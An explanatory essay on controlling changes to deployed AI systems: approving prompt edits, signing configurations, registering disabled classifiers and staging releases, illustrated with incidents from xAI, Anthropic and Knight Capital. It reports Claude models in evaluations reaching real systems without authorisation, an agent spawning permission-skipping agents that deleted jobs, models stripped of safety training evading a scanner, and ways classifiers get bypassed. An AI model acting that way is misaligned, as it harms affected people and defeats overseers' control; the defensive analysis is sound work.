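xAI had a rule in May 2025, and somebody got round it. A rule tells staff to obtain approval before they change the prompt. A technical barrier makes the servers reject a prompt that nobody has approved. With only a rule, one person who is hurried, careless or malicious can still put an edit in front of every user, and the operator finds out afterwards. Bayer's operators had a similar freedom when they overrode the interlock on the residue treater.

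Whoever maintains a barrier to unauthorised changes could also switch it off. A realistic aim is that nobody can do so alone, and that any attempt leaves a record. This has to apply to senior people too, because if a chief executive can tell an engineer to skip the approval, the barrier only protects users from changes made by junior staff.

Barriers to unauthorised changes could also delay an urgent fix if the approval software has a fault. Operators therefore need an emergency route, which should still record who used it and why.

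### Who may approve

OSHA leaves the choice of approver to the employer, so the table's assignments for the medication assistant are inferred.

| Type of edit | Who approves it | Who may not approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Nobody. The author records the reason for the exemption, and a colleague rechecks a sample. | – |
| Short review | One trained colleague | The author, or anyone the author manages |
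| Full review | A pharmacist and an engineer, each of whom can refuse | The person proposing the edit, or anyone whose bonus or targets depend on it |
| A change to the approval rules or to who has access | The head of safety and a senior engineer | Anyone who would gain access |

The person who proposes a change usually believes in it and may have promised it to someone. A separate approver has less reason to overlook a bad result, but only if refusing would not harm their career. The approver must also understand the hazard. An independent lawyer, for example, could not judge whether an answer about ibuprofen has left out something important.

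Requiring two approvers helps less than it seems to if they think alike. Suppose each misses a particular hazard with probability *q*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. The probability that both miss it is

*P* = *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*).

If two approvers each miss 20% of hazards, both miss the same hazard 4% of the time when their misses are independent, and 12% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. At Baltimore, a chemist and an engineer agreed on the water treatment after relying on the same laboratory test. Approvers should therefore come from different professions and write down their conclusions before they see each other's. Each also needs a defined question to answer. The pharmacist decides whether the answers are medically acceptable, and the engineer decides whether the tests ran on the exact configuration that users will get.

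### Enforcing the decision

Software teams keep their files in a repository, which stores every version and records who changed what. They can set the repository to reject an edit until the required people have approved it. Two other settings are especially important. One cancels an approval if the edit is changed afterwards, because otherwise someone could get a harmless draft approved and then rewrite it. The other applies the same rules to administrators as to everyone else.

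A protected repository protects only the copy stored in it. If the live system also reads instructions from a database or an administrator's web page, someone can edit them there. Signed releases guard against this. The release software computes a hash of the whole deployed configuration, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. Once the approvers have agreed, a signing service signs the hash with a secret key. Each server recomputes the hash before starting and does not start if the result differs from the signed hash. No employee should be able to use the key directly, because a signature would then show only that someone had access to the key, not that the approvers had agreed.

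The operator should log who proposed, approved and released each version, and keep the logs where those people can't alter them. xAI could date the May edit to about 3:15 a.m., so it probably had some record of it, but outsiders never saw that record. An operator that expects to have to explain an incident could let an outside auditor hold a copy of the log.

A server can also drift from the approved configuration after it starts, for example when a setting takes effect while it is running. Software should therefore recompute the hash every few minutes. Approved pieces of code can still assemble the wrong prompt, so the software should also repeat on the live system the comparison of sample conversations that engineers make after a code edit. This comparison should ignore text that is supposed to vary, such as the date. Any mismatch should alert somebody with the authority to restore the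 last approved version.

### Detecting altered safety training

A hash can show that a model file is the approved one, but it is less useful when engineers have a legitimate reason to convert the file. Quantising a model changes its hash even if its behaviour hardly changes. An operator that downloads a converted open-weight model may also have no trusted hash to compare it with.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a scanner that looks inside the model instead. The scanner runs 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse. It records the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each prompt. It then finds the direction that best separates the harmful group from the harmless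 one and measures the gap between them:

*s* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / *σ*.

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts along that direction, and *σ* is their pooled standard deviation. Safety training tends to push the two groups apart. A model passes with a score above 3.5, and a score below 2 suggests that it has no working safety training. An optional second check compares the model with a saved copy of the original. The model fails this check if the similarity between the two models' directions is below 0.8 (where 1 means identical) or if the score has changed by more than 20%.

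The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds, but it was only moderately accurate when Messenger tried it on 14 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. With each model's pass marks set using the other 13, the scanner put 10 of the 14 (71%) in the category that matched their labels. In two of the four misses, the scanner's harsher rating was arguably right, because the models complied with over 90% of a set of harmful requests. The scores were also imprecise, with a typical 95% confidence interval 3.4 points wide, almost as large as the pass mark.

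The other two misses are more worrying. Someone had modified a Gemma model to remove its refusals, and its compliance with 20 harmful requests rose from 5% to 100%, while its score fell only from 4.66 to 4.54. Messenger reported that the comparison with the original caught this model. However, at the layer where the groups separated best, the similarity was 0.83 and the score fell by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The similarity fell to 0.70 in other layers, so an operator would need to check them all. A modified Llama model complied with 97% of the requests and passed both checks. Messenger concluded that this kind of scan cannot detect such a change and must be followed by tests of the model's behaviour.

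The scanner would not have caught either Grok edit, because it examines only the model and both edits were to the prompt. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through a supplier's interface can't use it. It could still be a cheap extra check for an operator that runs its own copy of the model. That operator would have good reason to stop a release that failed the scan, but little reason to approve one just because it passed.

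### Approving a class of changes in advance

Some edits recur so often that approving each one separately adds little. An operator can instead approve the whole class once, much as a chemical plant approves a temperature range.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a comparable arrangement for medical devices, including software that uses AI. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the agency before it significantly changes an authorised device. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

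Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, the plan should describe the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make and set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed in advance. It should also assess the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how they might affect one another. A change that is outside the plan or fails the protocol falls under the ordinary rules. The FDA therefore authorises a method and its limits, and the manufacturer has to show that each change followed the method and stayed within the limits.

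Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, tried a more automated version of this idea on a language model's safeguards. Their system consists of a safety prompt, rules that look for suspicious wording, markings around untrusted documents and a filter on the answers. A second model reads examples of failures and proposes one edit at a time, choosing from only seven kinds, such as adding a search pattern or a sentence to the prompt. New text is limited to 500 characters and must not contain phrases such as "always comply".

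The software then compares the old and new versions on a separate set of questions. It accepts an edit only if unsafe answers do not increase, needless refusals rise by no more than two percentage points, and at least one of the two measures improves. It saves every version, logs every decision and can restore the previous version exactly.

In the first experiment these limits stopped nine of eleven proposals, five of them before any testing. The two accepted edits were meant to reduce needless refusals. On new questions, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 2.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used to develop the edits. It rose from 5.3% to 10.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, on which nobody had tested the edits before accepting them. Without any safeguards, GPT-5.3-Codex had a rate of 1.3%. The samples were too small to rule out chance, but Khan and colleagues concluded that sentences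 written to reduce refusals can act as permissions, and that each model needs its own test.

The acceptance test also produced errors in the other direction. In a later round it rejected a version because of one extra unsafe answer from Haiku, and that version then did best on fresh questions with GPT-5.3-Codex. The researchers also had to alter the test itself, because it had counted one unsafe answer out of 89 as worse than one out of 90 when the only difference was a missing result. They adopted their latest version, v22, after human review but without putting it through the test for each model. They disclosed all this and recommended that people review edits before release. An operator should give any change to the acceptance test, or any exception to it, its own full review.

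The medication assistant's owner could ask for advance approval to replace a leaflet with its new official edition, provided that sample questions still bring up the right passages and at least 99 of 100 questions about small children still lead to a referral. The approval should not cover any sentence that tells the model when not to refuse. It should also lapse when the model changes, because the evidence for it came from the old model.

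### Approving the 100-word limit

The word limit is an edit that needs full review, and the owner proposed it, so she can't approve it. She sends her hazard page and test results to a pharmacist and an engineer outside her team.

The pharmacist refuses the first version because many of the short answers, though they keep the warnings, no longer say how long to wait between doses. The owner rewrites the instruction so that warnings and dose intervals don't count towards the 100 words, adds a test for missing intervals, and reruns all the tests with new questions. This time the old version omits a necessary warning in 16 of 1,550 answers and the new one in 19. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.94 percentage points, just under her limit of one point. The pharmacist reads all 19 failures before signing, because a single missing warning about a dangerous combination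 of medicines could matter more than the average.

The engineer checks that the tested configuration has the same hash as the one awaiting release. The two approvals then record that hash, the test results, the start date and the assumptions behind the decision.

A week later, a colleague in customer support decides that 80 words would be even easier to read and changes the number on the live system. He means well, as the employee who edited Grok in February apparently did. The next automated check finds that the hash no longer matches, restores the approved version and sends the owner the colleague's name and the time of the edit. He can still propose 80 words, and the pharmacist will ask what the model leaves out at that length.

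## Temporary changes and switched-off classifiers

An approver can also agree to a change for a limited time. A plant might run for two weeks with a borrowed pump, or a chatbot operator might switch off a classifier while engineers find out why it is blocking harmless questions. OSHA's rule requires employers to address the time period of every change. The approver needs to know that period because someone who accepts scaffold poles under a pipe for an afternoon hasn't judged whether they are adequate for two months.

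### How plants control a disabled safeguard

The length of a change matters most when it disables a safeguard. Suppose an automatic shutdown fails on one in every 1,000 occasions when it is needed. If operators bypass it for a fraction *f* of the year, and danger is equally likely at any time, the chance that it will not work when needed is

*P* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *p*,

where *p* is its ordinary failure rate, here 0.001. A bypass of eight hours a year nearly doubles the chance of failure, to 0.19%. A week raises it to 2%, about 20 times the ordinary rate.

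Well-run plants therefore require more than approval for a bypass. The controls below are common industrial practice, but paragraph (l) doesn't mention bypasses specifically.

One named person is responsible for getting the safeguard back into service. Until then, another measure has to provide the same protection. If an interlock normally closes a valve when a vessel gets too hot, an operator might stand at the temperature gauge with authority to stop the feed. This works only if the operator can react in time, so checking the gauge once an hour can't replace an interlock that acts within two seconds.

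The approval also has an expiry date, after which staff must restore the safeguard or ask again. A register lists every safeguard currently out of service, and each new shift reads it. Without a register, two teams could each bypass a different safeguard on the same vessel, and neither would know that none were left. A register might also have exposed the habitual override at Bayer, because the same entry would have appeared at every restart.

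After reconnecting the safeguard, a technician simulates the dangerous condition and checks that the valve actually closes.

### The gap in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, it disclosed that these classifiers had not been running on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted about eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

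The cause was a flag, a setting that is sent with a request and changes how the system handles it. Anthropic had meant this one only for internal use, but the contractors' traffic carried it too. The flag turned off the classifiers' blocking. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) confirmed that it also turned off the logging of what they would have caught. An empty log could therefore have looked like evidence that the contractors had behaved well.

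The classifiers never ran on these platforms between the launch of the safeguards and April 2026, so nobody turned off a working safeguard, although the phrase "filters off" suggests otherwise. Introducing the safeguards was a change to the deployed configuration, and Anthropic may have reviewed it carefully while overlooking one group of users. The published accounts don't establish who applied the flag to the contractors' traffic, when, or with whose approval, so they don't support calling this an unreviewed change. The closest industrial counterpart is a failed pre-startup check, because nobody confirmed that the new protection worked everywhere it was supposed to.

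The accounts also do not explain how Anthropic found the gap. In the same month, an outsider told the company about another problem on the platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The investigation may have led staff to the larger gap, but only the timing suggests this.

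### Whether the gap caused harm

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message people sent through the platforms during the affected period for misuse. The Next Web reported that the model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from other red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

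This is reasonable evidence about ordinary contractors, although its strength depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. The evidence about red-teamers is weaker. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 had contained real misuse, the sample had an 8% chance of including it. Staff found no misuse in the 30 they read, but that result is statistically compatible with more than 30 bad transcripts among the 378.

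Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it expects serious help with a weapon to require weeks of repeated contact. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted that assumption because someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

The discovery also led Anthropic to revise its February 2026 risk report, which had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August the company changed the report's rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It separately raised its current rating for misalignment, the risk of harm from a model's own unwanted behaviour, also from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed that increase to recent cybersecurity incidents, so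 the classifier gap did not cause it.

A news report carried by Webull stated that Anthropic had fixed the issue but did not explain how. Removing the flag from the contractors' traffic would close this gap but would not reveal any others. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

Two other failures in the August report support that concern. In the first, according to thezvi, filters meant to remove certain transcripts from Anthropic's training data were misconfigured, unnoticed, for several generations of models. In the second, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended job on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks. Staff found out when one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake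 but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

### Anthropic's plan to prevent accidental exemptions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations" than its new standard ones. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that the controls are finished. The updates to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which run to 19 October 2026, don't mention them, though the roadmap covers only selected goals. One of those goals is to keep central records of all critical AI development activities by January 2027, which would make accidental exemptions easier to find.

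The word "accidentally" limits the plan to accidents. Software that warns an employee about a missing safeguard can prevent an accident, but it will not stop someone who dismisses the warning. To stop that person, the operator needs the technical barriers it uses against unauthorised prompt edits.

### Switching off a safeguard on purpose

Operators sometimes have good reasons to disable a safeguard. For example, an outside evaluator can't measure how well a model attacks computer systems if a classifier blocks every attempt. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from its classifiers and controls who gets this access.

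On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluations, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An evaluator's test environment should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error left it connected. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on that one layer of protection. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, which cannot replace a classifier that blocks an action before it happens.

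When organisations test Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to put other protections in place. By default, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself. The evaluators verify the isolation before every evaluation, and first let the model look for a way out under close human supervision. A separate monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the permitted targets, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

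The instructions must also state the boundaries as orders, such as "You should not access the internet," because a substitute protection that depends on a factual claim fails when the claim is wrong. In the July incidents, the evaluators told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false. Anthropic thinks this may have made the model doubt that the systems it reached were real.

Anthropic's overhaul of its reinforcement learning environments, which contain training tasks and scoring programs, is an example of checking something before restoring it. In April 2026 the company froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for faults, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repair, and each had to pass a new review before entering another training run. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed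 correct warnings as false alarms, so the person who wants something back in service should not be the only one who decides that a warning is false.

### A register with automatic expiry

The rest of the procedure is inferred from industrial practice and these incidents. Suppose some pharmacists want to test how the medication assistant's main model answers questions about overdoses. The safety classifier blocks most of their test questions, so they ask for an exemption.

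| Register entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Safeguard disabled | The classifier that screens incoming messages |
| Scope | Six named accounts on a private test website |
| Reason | To find out how the main model handles overdose questions by itself |
| Owner | The pharmacist leading the test |
| Approvers | A pharmacist and an engineer from outside the team |
| Substitute protection | Only the six testers can see the answers, and an engineer checks the access log daily |
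| Start and expiry | 9 a.m. on 2 November to 5 p.m. on 13 November |
| Restoration test | Each account sends a message that the classifier should block |

The entry lists specific accounts because a label such as "internal" can end up covering people nobody meant to exempt. A person's exemption also shouldn't automatically extend to the AI agents they run, since an agent may read web pages containing an attacker's hidden instructions.

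Software should enforce the expiry. For every message, the server compares the current time with the expiry time in the register and turns the classifier back on if the exemption has lapsed. If the server can't read the register, it runs the classifier. An email reminder would be easier to build, but the exemption would continue if the person who received it was on holiday. With a 30-day limit, an exemption lasting eleven months would need about ten renewals, and each would give an approver a chance to ask why contractors had it.

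The register helps only with exemptions that somebody has entered. Once a day, software should therefore list the exemptions in force on the live system and alert the owner to any missing from the register.

### Checking that a classifier is running

An operator needs a list of every route by which text can reach the model. For the medication assistant, the routes might include the website, the phone app, a customer support tool, a contractor's rating platform and a backup server. People tend to forget routes they don't use, so it is safer to compile the list from the model's access records, which show every credential that has called it, and then ask who owns each one. As thezvi observed, someone who claims to have got past a classifier may have found a route without one rather than fooled it.

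The operator should then send test messages through each route. These should be harmless but similar enough to dangerous messages that a working classifier reliably blocks them. Antivirus makers do something similar with a harmless standard file that their products detect as a virus. A secret code word would be a weaker test, because a simple rule could catch it even if the classifier had stopped working.

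Each test has to confirm that the system blocked the message and logged the block. It must also use an ordinary account, because engineers often label their test traffic as internal, and at Anthropic an internal-use label disabled the classifiers. A test message sent from a contractor's account would probably have exposed that gap on the first day.

Partial failures take longer to find. If a route uses 20 servers and the classifier has failed on one, a test sent to a random server has a 5% chance of finding the fault. Even 24 hourly tests would miss it 29% of the time, so the operator should test each server directly.

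Between tests, software can compare the number of messages sent to the model with the number of classifier decisions logged. Every message should have a matching decision, recorded as "allowed" when the classifier finds nothing wrong. If a route handles 2,000 messages and the log contains only 1,900 decisions, 100 messages went through unscreened or unrecorded. Anthropic's contractors generated roughly 400,000 exchanges a day on average, and this check would have produced an alert for each day's traffic, provided that the software took its message count from the model and not from the classifier.

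If a system logs only the messages it blocks, the operator has to judge whether a silence is suspicious. When a route carries *n* messages a day and the classifier normally blocks a share *r* of them, the chance of a day without any blocks is approximately

*P*₀ = e^(−*nr*).

If a classifier usually blocks 0.5% of messages, the chance of it blocking none of 2,000 messages in a day is about 1 in 22,000, so one day without blocks is a strong sign of a fault. On a route with 50 messages a day, 78% of days would have no blocks anyway. It would take 12 such days in a row to reach the usual 5% significance level, and test messages would find the problem much sooner.

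The operator should also decide in advance what happens when the classifier is down. Blocking every message would be safest for many products, but a parent may be asking the medication assistant about a child who has just swallowed tablets. During the outage, the assistant could stop using the main model and show a fixed page with the emergency and poison-advice numbers. A time limit can also let individual messages through unscreened. If messages go through whenever the classifier takes longer than two seconds, someone might get past it by sending very long ones.

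### Emergency edits

Paragraph (l) of OSHA's standard has no exception for emergencies. But paragraph (f) requires written procedures for emergency shutdown, which must state when to shut down and assign responsibility to qualified operators. An operator who shuts down a reactor under such a procedure is following an approved instruction and doesn't need to wait for a review.

An AI operator can also approve its emergency actions in advance. The assignments and times below are suggestions for the medication assistant.

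| Emergency action | Who may act at once | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Take the assistant offline or restore the last approved configuration | Any on-call engineer | A review of the cause on the next working day |
| Make a classifier stricter | Any on-call engineer | A check for needless refusals the same day, and a full review within 72 hours |
| Edit the system prompt | An on-call engineer and a second trained person | A short set of safety tests before release, and a full review within 72 hours |
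| Loosen or switch off a classifier | An engineer and a pharmacist together, with a substitute protection already in place | Automatic restoration after four hours, and a full review on the next working day |

A prompt edit needs a second person to check it because it can create a new hazard while removing the old one. Patching the prompt, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in April 2025, may be the fastest way to help. But a hurried instruction never to discuss doses might also stop the medication assistant from telling a parent that a child has taken too much.

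The strictest rule covers loosening a classifier, which may be the most tempting emergency edit. If a faulty classifier starts blocking half of all messages, customers will complain immediately. Switching it off will end the complaints, but it will also let through dangerous messages that nobody will complain about.

When making the edit, the engineer should record the reason, the evidence of harm and who agreed. Software can save the time, the exact text before and after the edit, and the hash of the new configuration. In the full review, reviewers then consider the same questions as for any other change, and also whether the situation justified using the emergency route. Someone should count how often staff use that route, because a team that declares an emergency every week is bypassing the ordinary review.

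If the deadline passes without a review of an emergency fix, the software should alert the head of safety and, if nobody decides within an hour, take the assistant offline. It should not undo the edit automatically, because that could bring back the fault that caused the emergency. For example, if the on-call engineer had added a line to stop the assistant from giving a wrong dose, removing it after 72 hours would let the assistant give parents the wrong dose again. An exemption can expire automatically because its expiry turns a safeguard back on.

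## Releasing a change in stages and reversing it

What runs on the servers after a change may differ from what the approvers signed. In July 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, a few servers at a time over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

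The missed server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started the old function, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled. According to the order against Knight from the SEC, the US market regulator, the server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

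### A release checklist

The pre-startup safety review that OSHA requires is meant to catch this kind of mismatch. The table adapts it for the medication assistant. The left column paraphrases the rule, and the rest is inference.

| OSHA's check | Check before release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and equipment match the design specifications | The running configuration matches the approved one | The hash from every server, including the backup, and the full text that the model receives in the sample conversations |
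| The modification has met the management-of-change requirements | The approval covers this exact configuration, and the team has met every condition attached to it | The signed approval |
| Employees have completed training | Support staff and pharmacists know what is changing and when | Their replies to a short briefing, including what to do if a customer reports a missing warning |
| Safety procedures are in place and adequate | Monitors work | A planted faulty answer that produces an alert, and a reply from the person on call |
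| Emergency procedures are in place and adequate | The team has rehearsed the rollback | The time it took, and test results from the restored version |

Someone other than the engineer making the release should complete the checklist and attach the evidence, because ticking boxes isn't enough. Bayer's reviewers, for example, ticked "yes" for operating procedures that existed only as an outdated draft.

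The alert has to reach somebody who is expected to act on it. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's accident, its software sent staff 97 e-mails naming the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A checklist can confirm that the right version is running, but not that the version is good. In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its Claude models edit files and run commands, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the three causes Anthropic eventually found. All three were changes to the product around the models, and customers who called the models directly from their own software were unaffected.

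On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had made Claude slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and the company accepted the loss. It explained the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users left it at medium. After more complaints, the company reversed the change on 7 April and said it had been the wrong trade-off.

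On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save time and money. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so it can see why it changed a file or ran a command. The servers also keep recently processed text in a temporary store, called a cache, so they don't have to process it again, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after more than an hour, the servers would have to reprocess the conversation anyway, so the engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point.

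The code deleted Claude's record of its reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also repeatedly made the cached text unusable, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, much like the one proposed for the medication assistant. Claude was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The company had tested the prompt for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. It released the limit with Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be wordy.

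While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. It did not name the evaluation or say how many others it had run, so outsiders can't judge how easily chance could produce such a drop. But deleting a line from a prompt takes little effort, so the company didn't need strong evidence to do it.

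These changes made Claude Code perform worse. Neither Anthropic nor the press documented a loss of safety behaviour, such as Claude becoming more likely to help with something dangerous. An operator could overlook such a loss for the same reasons, and might get fewer complaints about it.

### Why the causes were hard to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different users on different dates, so the complaints together looked like a vague, intermittent decline. Someone who had set the effort back to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Another user might have encountered the lower effort in early March and the bug three weeks later. The first two changes were both live from 26 March to 7 April, and between 10 and 16 April none of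 the three should have affected anyone with an up-to-date version.

Complaint totals, like average test scores, can hide a serious problem that affects only a few sessions. Suppose 5% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a bug raises this to 15% in the 10% of sessions that have been idle for an hour. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%, which looks like normal weekly variation. Comparing idle sessions with the rest would show that their complaint rate had tripled, but someone would first have to suspect that idleness mattered.

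Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files and concluded that Claude had begun editing code sooner and doing less research first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), which has the same title as Anthropic's post, Willison agreed that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

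The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test lasting a few minutes would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

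The bug also arose where three parts of the system met, so a reviewer who saw only one part might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty edit. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This result supports showing reviewers more of the surrounding system, but the test covered only one edit, which was already known to be faulty. Anthropic did not say how often Opus 4.7 reports bugs in sound code.

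### What Anthropic promised to do

Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the tool's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It had also built tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit. Instructions written for one model should now be given only to that model.

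The company promised a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable. That promise would have covered the cut in reasoning effort, because the tests had already shown a small loss. It might not have covered the deletion of old reasoning, which the engineers saw as an efficiency improvement. It is safer to release every edit gradually by default, unless it is exempt from review, because then nobody has to foresee the harm.

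Edits made to save computing power are likely to remain common. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* linked such edits to an industry-wide shortage of computing power.

A rollback needs checking too. InfoQ reported that one Reddit user still found the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user's finding appears to be unverified, but an operator can check its own rollbacks by comparing hashes again after each one.

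### Exposing a few users first

In a staged release, the operator gives a change to a small share of users and extends it to more users only if the results are acceptable. Software engineers call this canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail.

Engineers have to look at the two groups separately, because a rise of one percentage point in the total is easy to miss. They should also compare the new version with the old one over the same hours, because comparing this week with last week would mix the effect of the change with other events, such as a flu outbreak that brings more parents to the medication assistant.

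According to *Canary Analysis* (2018), Google's automated system checks whether the new version is "meaningfully worse" than the old one, without trying to establish that either is healthy in absolute terms. If both versions of the assistant omit the same warning, this comparison will show no difference, so the operator still needs the fixed minimum in its specification.

Before a new safety classifier affects any users, it can run in a shadow deployment, where it scores real messages while the old classifier continues to make the decisions. Engineers read the cases where the two disagree. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language* (2025) describes a platform that keeps several versions of such protections running side by side, so that customers can move to a new version gradually and switch back instantly. Shadowing works less well for the main model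 because users reply to the old version's answers, so engineers can't see how they would have replied to the new version's.

Google strongly advises running only one staged release at a time, because overlapping releases can contaminate each other's results. A team with 16 reviewed edits a week can't release each one separately over several days. It could combine compatible edits into one weekly release, test that exact combination, and withdraw the whole release if something goes wrong. The larger the bundle, the longer it takes to find the faulty edit, so an edit that had a full review should be released by itself. Urgent fixes can still use the emergency route.

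### How long to wait

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, described how long it waits between release stages in a reprinted article (AWS, 2021). A typical change starts on a single machine that handles at most 10% of the requests in one area. The release software waits at least an hour before continuing, then at least 12 hours after the first region has the change, and two to four hours after each later group of regions. It also waits for a minimum number of requests, because problems may not appear when traffic is low. The release takes four or five working days.

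For prompt edits, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. An operator shouldn't simply copy these figures. Amazon's alarms respond mostly to crashes and delays, which software detects at once, whereas an answer that omits an ulcer warning arrives on time and looks normal. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on staged release for models whose input data keep shifting.

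The waiting time should depend on how rare a fault the operator wants to catch. Suppose the medication assistant handles a million conversations a day, 1% of them reach the new version, and it has a dangerous fault in one conversation in 10,000. The expected number of cases a day is

λ = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 1.

The chance of seeing no cases in *t* days is e^(−λ*t*), which is 37% after one day and 5% after three, assuming that the operator detects every case. One day without a case is therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent, and three days without one is much stronger evidence. Over those three days, about three people would encounter the fault, compared with about 300 if everyone had received the new version immediately.

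The weak assumption here is that every case is detected. If the monitors and pharmacists find only one case in five, the expected number of detected cases falls to 0.2 a day, and it takes 15 days to reach the same 95% chance of detecting at least one. Better monitoring may save more time than a larger first group, and it exposes nobody to extra risk.

Later stages catch rarer faults. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one case in each stage, again with perfect detection.

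| Share of users and waiting time | Fault in 1 of 10,000 conversations | Fault in 1 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for three days | 95% | 26% |
| 10% for one day | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 50% for one day | Almost certain | 99% |

One case is enough only if the old version never has the fault. Suppose the old version omits a vital warning in one conversation in 10,000 and the new version does so in two in 10,000. At 1% exposure, the operator would expect nine cases in nine days if nothing had changed, and 18 if the rate had doubled. An operator who rolled back at 15 cases would catch the doubling 79% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time, but three days would be far too short for this test.

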